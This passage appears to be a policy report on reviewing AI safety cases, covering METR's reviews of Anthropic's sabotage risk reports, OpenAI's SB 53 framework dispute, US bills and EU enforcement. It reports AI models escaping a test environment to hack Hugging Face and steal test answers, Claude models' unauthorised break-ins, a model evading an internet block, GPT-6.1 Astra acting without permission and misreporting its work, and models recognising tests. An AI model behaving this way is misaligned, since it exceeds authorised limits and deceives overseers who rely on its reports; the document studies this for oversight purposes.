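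The second sub-claim is false only if the model has both abilities, so it can still be true if one set of tests is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests missed a real ability and the same chance for the awareness tests. If the two errors are independent, the chance of both is 1%, though a flaw common to both sets of tests could push it close to 10%. The first sub-claim has no such safeguard. If there is a 20% chance that it is wrong, the argument has about a 21% chance of failing (1 − 0.8 × 0.99), and perfect tests would only lower that to 20%. These are chances that the argument is unsound, not that the model causes harm. On these figures, a reviewer should probably look hardest at the first sub-claim, although most of the work goes into the tests.

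Reviewers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that could overturn a step in the argument. For the company that tested its model for two days in English, one defeater is that the model may reveal more about biological weapons in other languages. The company can remove the doubt with new tests, or openly accept the remaining risk and explain why it is tolerable.

A reviewer also has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim, by asking whether the result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and that a model without it would look harmless in 95% of tests. If a dangerous model would also look harmless 60% of the time, because the testers used only English, a clean result raises the reviewer's confidence to just 61%. If a dangerous model would look harmless only 5% of the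 time, confidence rises to 95%. Barrett and colleagues tried this method on DeepMind's evidence but didn't publish any numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective. The two reviewers who did the work found it useful mainly because it made them consider the evidence from several angles.

### Four person-months on a DeepMind safety case

The DeepMind review took six reviewers about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. As Leveson recommends, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case.

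Many of the problems the reviewers found were with basic terms. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The paper covered "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "the model" included the tools and software around it.

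The first sub-claim turned out to be weak. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. DeepMind said "threat modelling and examples" supported this, but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples and called the premise an "intuitive analogy".

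The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Neither required stealth. But both were accidents, and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. Knight's loss also falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. It doesn't refute the whole safety case, but it makes it hard to argue that people under normal oversight *cannot* cause severe harm.

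The reviewers found the tests more convincing. They thought the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities in real use. To its credit, DeepMind had listed several reasons its argument might fail, but it had not estimated how serious they were or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

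Even after reading DeepMind's safety framework and the document it published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise. If it was research, some of their criticism is too harsh, since they judged it by the standards of a case that supports a real decision. If it informed the decision, the gaps are more worrying. The review is useful to anyone else who writes a safety case, but it doesn't report any changes by DeepMind in response.

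### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had much closer contact with Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through their misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion. METR began work on 20 August and finished in late October, when both models were already in use.

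Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and an internal review of it. METR then asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this reasoning to check on a model, and training that rewards or penalises its content can make it less reliable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

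This is probably the clearest example in AI of a company learning something because it had to explain itself. METR didn't know the answer, but it asked a follow-up question that made Anthropic check. Anthropic later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models and suggested steps to reduce such pressure in future ones.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR added some new issues between the two versions, so Anthropic must have dealt with at least 11 of the original 23.

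### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the version of 11 February. METR again agreed that the risk is very low but found several supporting claims weak. For example, it thought the model might recognise that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

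Anthropic received a draft of METR's criticism on 25 February and sent back a revised report on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. In the second review, METR dropped 2 of its 8 significant issues and 6 of its 15 minor ones. It also removed a point that Anthropic had already answered privately. METR had mostly agreed with one of Anthropic's four main claims, that its training methods were unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and it now fully agreed.

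METR changed its mind on other points because of information Anthropic gave it privately. In one case, Anthropic's automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks, but staff had looked at those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. Exchanges like this can make a review more accurate, but the public has to trust METR's account of them.

The next review covered a different argument. In the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which came out in May,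 found several problems with this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 30% would have given the same answers as sixteen people who thought it was 0.1%.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
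- Managers or colleagues followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied a higher risk.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". It agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR (2026) explained in a summary of the review that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

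It took two reviews to find one mistake in the survey results. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold. In March, METR objected that three had first called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. METR also said that all five had changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. The revised report of 3 March didn't resolve this objection. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR then expected Anthropic to correct the report.

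### Wording, analysis or practice

The appendices to METR's 2026 reviews list the objections METR dropped after each revision, so they can be sorted by what METR had asked Anthropic to do. For October 2025, METR gave only the total number of objections before and after revision.

| Review | Objections dropped | Wording | New analysis or reasoning | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | At least 11 | Not listed separately | Includes a corrected account of training | Steps suggested for future models |
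| March 2026 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The two wording changes in March were separating two claims that Anthropic had run together and reporting a low test score it already had. The other seven objections concerned the reasoning. The two significant ones were that Anthropic had considered only some of the ways training might produce bad goals, and that it should specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form someone could test. The division between wording and reasoning is approximate, because Anthropic could have satisfied some of the seven just by deleting a sentence.

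Both changes in May were to wording. Anthropic had to report the missing survey answer correctly and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR wrote its updated review before the new public version appeared, so it reviewed changes it expected Anthropic to make.

None of the 11 objections that METR dropped in 2026 required a change in how Anthropic builds or monitors its models. Similarly, about 90% of the offshore regulator's notes led only to clearer arguments or more information. If each of METR's objections independently had the same 10% chance of changing practice, there would still be a 31% chance that none of the 11 would. Anthropic also had less than a week between METR's draft of 25 February and its own revision, which is enough time to revise the text but not to rebuild a monitoring system.

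METR did recommend changes in practice, and its recommendations are the same in both versions of the March review. One was that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of its coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10%. By August a monitor saw about half of the text from the company's AI agents at some point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of a later risk report. That figure may not measure the same thing as METR's. Anthropic also aims, under its own policy, to log and analyse all critical AI development work, so it might have expanded its monitoring without METR's advice.

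A different sort of review provides better evidence of a practical change. In February and March 2026, someone from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system to look for weaknesses. The same blog reports that this person found several new ones and that Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The reviewer tested the safeguard instead of the argument about it, and a specific weakness in a monitoring system is much easier to fix than an inadequate survey.

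Anthropic also changed its practices after Claude models took unauthorised actions on the internet during security tests in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described changes the company had made over the previous month, when an independent review by METR was still only planned. A public incident may persuade a developer more than a reviewer's objection does.

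### What reviewers had to take on trust

All three of METR's reviews came after the models were in use, so none of them could have affected the decision to release. In March, METR admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is reasonable evidence for estimating the risk of a model that is already out, but no reviewer can have this evidence before a launch.

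The reviewers also depended on the company's good faith. In 2025 METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for newer models. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but it managed to interview only one, and noticed no major inconsistencies. In 2026 it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five survey respondents. Anthropic itself found and reported the mistake about training pressure, after investigating its own answer. A company that wanted to hide the mistake could have repeated its first answer, and METR probably wouldn't have known.

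Anthropic could have blocked publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't, and the only change it obtained was in March, when METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained its models. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing. But a reviewer that hopes for access next year may soften its criticism without being asked. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

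A review can also miss a serious problem that lies outside its scope. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about other risks during those months, and stated in its May review that it had not examined the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August report.

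Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and elects most of the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, log of policy changes). The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). An outside opinion on that report would have been especially useful because Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

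### Proposals for stricter safety cases

Several researchers want developers to write better arguments in the first place. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because test planes haven't crashed. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests at release found no serious problem. A developer can make this argument honestly, but it comes too late to influence how the model was trained.

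Outside reviewers propose that developers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the model. The developer should base it on a full risk assessment that identifies what could go wrong, decides how much risk is acceptable, and records how each hazard is controlled. The reviewers also want safety cases to argue how the evidence supports each claim. One published template goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those tests are enough. Without these steps, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

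Starting earlier would help with the timing problem, since a company could still change its training data or methods in response to criticism. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers understand quite well why a design choice makes an engine safer, while AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A record of careful decisions is therefore less useful for a model than for an engine, though still better than no record.

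Barrett and colleagues concentrate on what reviewers need. They recommend that a developer give reviewers at least the following:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and how long the case remains valid
- a definition of the harm it rules out, with reasons for drawing the line there
- a description of the system and of who will use it, for what, and under what supervision
- the risk assessment behind the case, and the parts of the argument the developer thinks are weakest

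The developer could show confidential parts of the safety case only to trusted reviewers, but should tell everyone else that those parts exist and what role they play. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, so that they don't simply adopt its assumptions. They can also write a *counter-case*, a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify the release. In one of the three counter-cases they wrote for DeepMind, Barrett and colleagues argued that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it.

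Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical of a related idea, that regulators should review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are weak reasons to avoid counter-cases, which take little effort and gave Barrett and colleagues some of their best objections.

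Stricter methods will take time. Fitting a review as long as DeepMind's into the three weeks before a launch would require between five and six people working full time, and would cover only one round of criticism. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers in close contact with the developer could save time by rejecting a case early if it lacks basic information, instead of spending weeks filling the gaps themselves. The documents may also get longer. Anthropic's August report already runs to 186 pages, and some offshore safety cases became so long that workers stopped reading them.

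METR has tried a different approach, writing the risk assessment itself instead of criticising the developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. This approach avoids a company framing the argument in its own favour, but METR still needed the companies to cooperate.

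Anthropic thinks that voluntary review is not enough in the long run. Its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Anthropic may partly want its competitors to take on burdens that it already has. But if a third party with this power had applied METR's standard to Opus 4.6 before its release, it would probably have told Anthropic to provide better evidence than a survey of 16 employees.

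## Developers judged by safety rules they wrote themselves

METR could tell Anthropic that its survey was weak, but it had no power to penalise the company for relying on it. In California, SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state can penalise those that don't. This duty may have had its first test in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one line of OpenAI's framework meant.

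### What SB 53 makes binding

Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what measures it takes when a model crosses one, and how it reviews those measures before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds and the measures.

With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework. The report can be part of a *system card*, the technical report that AI companies usually publish with a model. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for it later.

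SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework. The good-faith exception covers only these statements, and only if they were also reasonable. On the face of the text, a developer that broke its framework through an honest misreading would still break the law.

The main weakness is that the developer can change the rules it has to follow. It must review its framework at least once a year, but can amend the framework at any time without anyone's consent. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

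Suppose the company that tested its model for two days in English had promised in its framework to test for ten days in five languages. It could amend the promise, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A court might hold that an unpublished change can't replace a published promise, but the section doesn't settle this. A company that had promised only "appropriate testing" wouldn't need to amend anything. Employers in the civil rights research did best when they had specific goals, but SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises, which are the easiest to break.

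The duty to justify changes has some value because critics can quote a weak justification. But it applies after the developer has made the change, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that people mostly defend decisions they have already made.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, could do more about this weakness. The Act creates a state office that could in principle use its rulemaking power to define terms that developers now define for themselves, though it's too early to know whether it will. The Act wasn't in effect during any of the events below.

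### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on the company's safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). A model counts as high if, for example, it could automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents the model's High cybersecurity rating as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to count as High, but it couldn't rule this out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model.

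The High rating triggered several requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Most dealt with hackers who might misuse or steal the model. But one required large-scale internal deployments to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint five days after the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

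OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, which is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

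OpenAI published this explanation before the complaint, so the company didn't make it up in response. But the disputed safeguards were for internal use, and staff were already using the model when the explanation appeared.

### Which reading fits the text better

The requirement's wording supports the Midas Project. It applies "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The item above it, on misuse, applies only "for external deployment". Whoever drafted the list put conditions on both items and could have included autonomy as one.

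A separate part of the framework covers long-range autonomy directly. One potential response it lists is a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would largely duplicate that part.

OpenAI's reading has some support too. In April 2025, in the framework's description of the risks of a High cyber rating, next to the safeguards, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine its management of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", so it didn't invent that condition for this release. OpenAI also calls the framework's safeguards "risk-specific", so it would make sense to require one only where the matching risk exists.

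But another passage suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it. The framework lists claims a company could use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could have made this claim in a Safeguards Report, which explains how well its safeguards work and what risk remains.

OpenAI might have found that report hard to write. In the system card, it admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also admitted that its internal monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because the monitoring didn't work in real time and so couldn't prevent harm.

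The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI thought its own cybersecurity tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert deception but strong skill at sabotage, and noted that this skill might weaken arguments that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities.

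OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rules.

The Midas Project's interpretation fits what OpenAI wrote better, but OpenAI's account of what it meant is believable. OpenAI's narrow reading let it carry on as before, which has the same effect as technical evasion, but the 2025 wording is some evidence that the company sincerely held that view.

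If a court agreed with the Midas Project, sincerity would probably protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, provided they were also reasonable, but it wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards. However, for a company at the law's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation equals only about 18 hours of revenue. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53's section on frameworks has no such rule, but adding one would be easy and would give developers a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

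### What California did next

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. As far as public reports show, it had not announced any finding on the complaint by early December 2026.

The argument about autonomy became harder for OpenAI to use in July, when two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. They reportedly operated by themselves for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

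Critics also thought the models might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had set a standard for adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models had reached it on a plain reading of the framework. But one route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that this left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer directly but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

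California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

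AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, so the company's published promises may still matter. But the state can argue public nuisance without first proving what a line in OpenAI's framework meant. It can also point to an actual attack, whereas the February complaint was about a missing precaution.

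### How OpenAI's framework changed

OpenAI loosened its framework before SB 53 became law. Until April 2025, it said it wouldn't release models that posed more than a "medium" risk. It then said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published a log of the main changes, although SB 53 didn't yet require it to justify them.

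On 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

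| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other company policies | Covered, but without working risk levels |
| Large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards | No specific safeguard |
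| A model at the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has set a standard for safeguards | Don't deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Material changes | No deadline for giving reasons | Published justification within 30 days |

The new document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, which is an improvement if OpenAI acts on it. But its commitments are weaker. It repeats OpenAI's earlier definitions of High and Critical cyber capability almost word for word, renaming them Tier 2 and Tier 3, but replaces the safeguards that went with them with a promise of "appropriate" measures. Because the document omits the disputed line, a complaint like the Midas Project's would be much harder to bring under it.

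California might still be able to use the older framework against OpenAI. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But proving that a company misled people about following a rule is harder than proving that it broke the rule.

This roughly fits Edelman's theory, which would predict that a company produces a document for the law while making its main decisions elsewhere. However, the comparison covers only one company, and the EU Code also influenced the new document. OpenAI also seems to take its voluntary framework fairly seriously. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards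 and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that it asked the state to strengthen SB 53 the same month. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already released, had reached Critical for cybersecurity.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). It had improved in other ways, such as giving up less easily on difficult tasks.

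OpenAI abandoned a planned release date, so it changed a decision and not just a document. It is harder to tell whether the law had anything to do with that change. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the company's own standards for staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly to users.

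SB 53 probably didn't require the decision. In its legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The framework's levels for loss of control depend mostly on what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. A model that fails to ask permission doesn't clearly reach any of them. OpenAI could probably have released Astra and truthfully said it had followed the framework.

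The law may have had an indirect effect. California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and another incident would have given the state more evidence. L in the earlier model had therefore risen, though mainly because of general laws against dangerous or deceptive conduct. OpenAI also had its own reasons. On 20 September, a different AI model had got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. Customers also won't pay much for an AI agent that misreports its work.

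OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. This was still a larger change than any known to have followed from the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. It resulted from tests OpenAI ran on its own model and a standard OpenAI could have lowered.

### Bills that would let someone else decide

Three proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would also create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December 2026.

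| Proposal | Who checks the models | How it could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

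The MONITOR Act would be at the top of the ladder of duties. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53. Under the original July version, developers would have written their own plans for managing severe risks and submitted to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a company's development work if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). It would have been hard to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex met that test.

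The SAFE AI Act would have been the most useful in that dispute because it would have evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment, and the missing safeguards were for a model that OpenAI's own staff were using. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could have asked about the safeguards before approving the release, but by then staff would already have been using the model. Both bills would leave words such as "dangerous" open to argument, but the company that wanted to release the model would no longer have the final say on what they meant.

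The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January and may get help from some Republicans, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from a single backer.

The bill would allow emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028. OpenAI took only seven months to go from its first model with a High cybersecurity rating to one it rated Critical.

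## Compliance talks backed by sanctions in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous AI model, a power that all three American bills would create in the United States. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval before a release. For a year before it gained this power, developers had the same duties but the Commission couldn't enforce them. Comparing the two periods gives a rough test of whether talks between a regulator and a developer work better when the regulator can impose penalties. Unlike most evidence on consultation, this comparison involves AI developers, but the second period is only four months old.

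### What developers owe the AI Office

The AI Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm such as biological attacks, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks, secure their models and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Developers that sign the Code of Practice do this mainly through three documents: a safety framework with the developer's general rules, a model report on how the developer applies them to one model, and an incident report on something that has gone wrong.

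The model report is the closest of the three to a safety case.

| | British offshore safety case | Model report under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Risks are acceptable |
| Who sets the standard | The law | The developer |
| Deadline for something new | Before it operates | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| What the regulator does | Accepts or refuses it | Reads it and may ask questions |
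| What triggers an update | A material change to the installation | Includes incidents or near misses that cast doubt on the justification |

The last row comes from *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's reading of the Code. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In this respect the Code requires more than the offshore rules, because a developer may have to rewrite its argument even if the model hasn't changed.

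Suppose the company that tested its model for two days in English had signed the Code. Its model report would have to justify why the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon was acceptable, though by a standard the company had written itself. The report would also have to describe what could undermine that conclusion, such as a discovery that the model answers more freely in French.

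In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code also leaves developers to decide what counts as an adequate justification. One of her examples is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, which doesn't show whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success at the task, so it was more likely to overestimate the danger than to miss it. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and relied mainly on its good behaviour. Martino Lena thinks that choices like these may be defensible, but that developers present them as technical details.

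She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where a developer has to make such a judgement, so that each developer would have to explain its decision. This would make it easier to compare companies, and an official could ask why one developer counts refusals as successes and another doesn't. But the official couldn't tell from the list which answers were good enough.

The Code also requires developers to state in their safety frameworks who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The Commission published this interpretation, with a checklist, almost 15 months after the duties began. A checklist helps companies that want to comply, but it also makes symbolic compliance easier, since a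 company could name a "risk owner" who has no authority to delay a launch. The same part of the Code requires developers to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, which is harder to fake.

### A year of talks without penalties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but only for models that reached the market on or after that date. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. During the first year, the AI Office received information from developers and relied on compliance dialogues.

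By March 2026, at least one official was complaining that larger providers had hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were also reluctant to share a summary of their training data that the law already required. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer must publish this summary on its website by the time a model goes on the EU market.

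This is some evidence that a duty without penalties doesn't work well on the companies that matter most, but it is one official's impression, without figures. Large developers may also have had special reasons to be secretive about training data, since copyright owners can use a summary to find out whether a company used their work. The developers may have been more open about safety tests.

Cooperation also varied between large companies. In May 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said OpenAI had offered access to its technology on its own initiative, while talks with Anthropic had been good but hadn't reached that stage, according to KFGO. OpenAI was promoting a cybersecurity plan to European governments at the time, so it had a commercial reason to cooperate.

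The companies also told the Commission about some of their worst failures before the penalties began. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI had briefed them on the Hugging Face attack before going public, and that Anthropic had done the same with its Claude models' break-ins at three organisations (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The talks may have made this easier, because the companies already knew whom to call. But the Commission's new powers were due to start two days later, and neither company would have wanted to be hiding something at that point.

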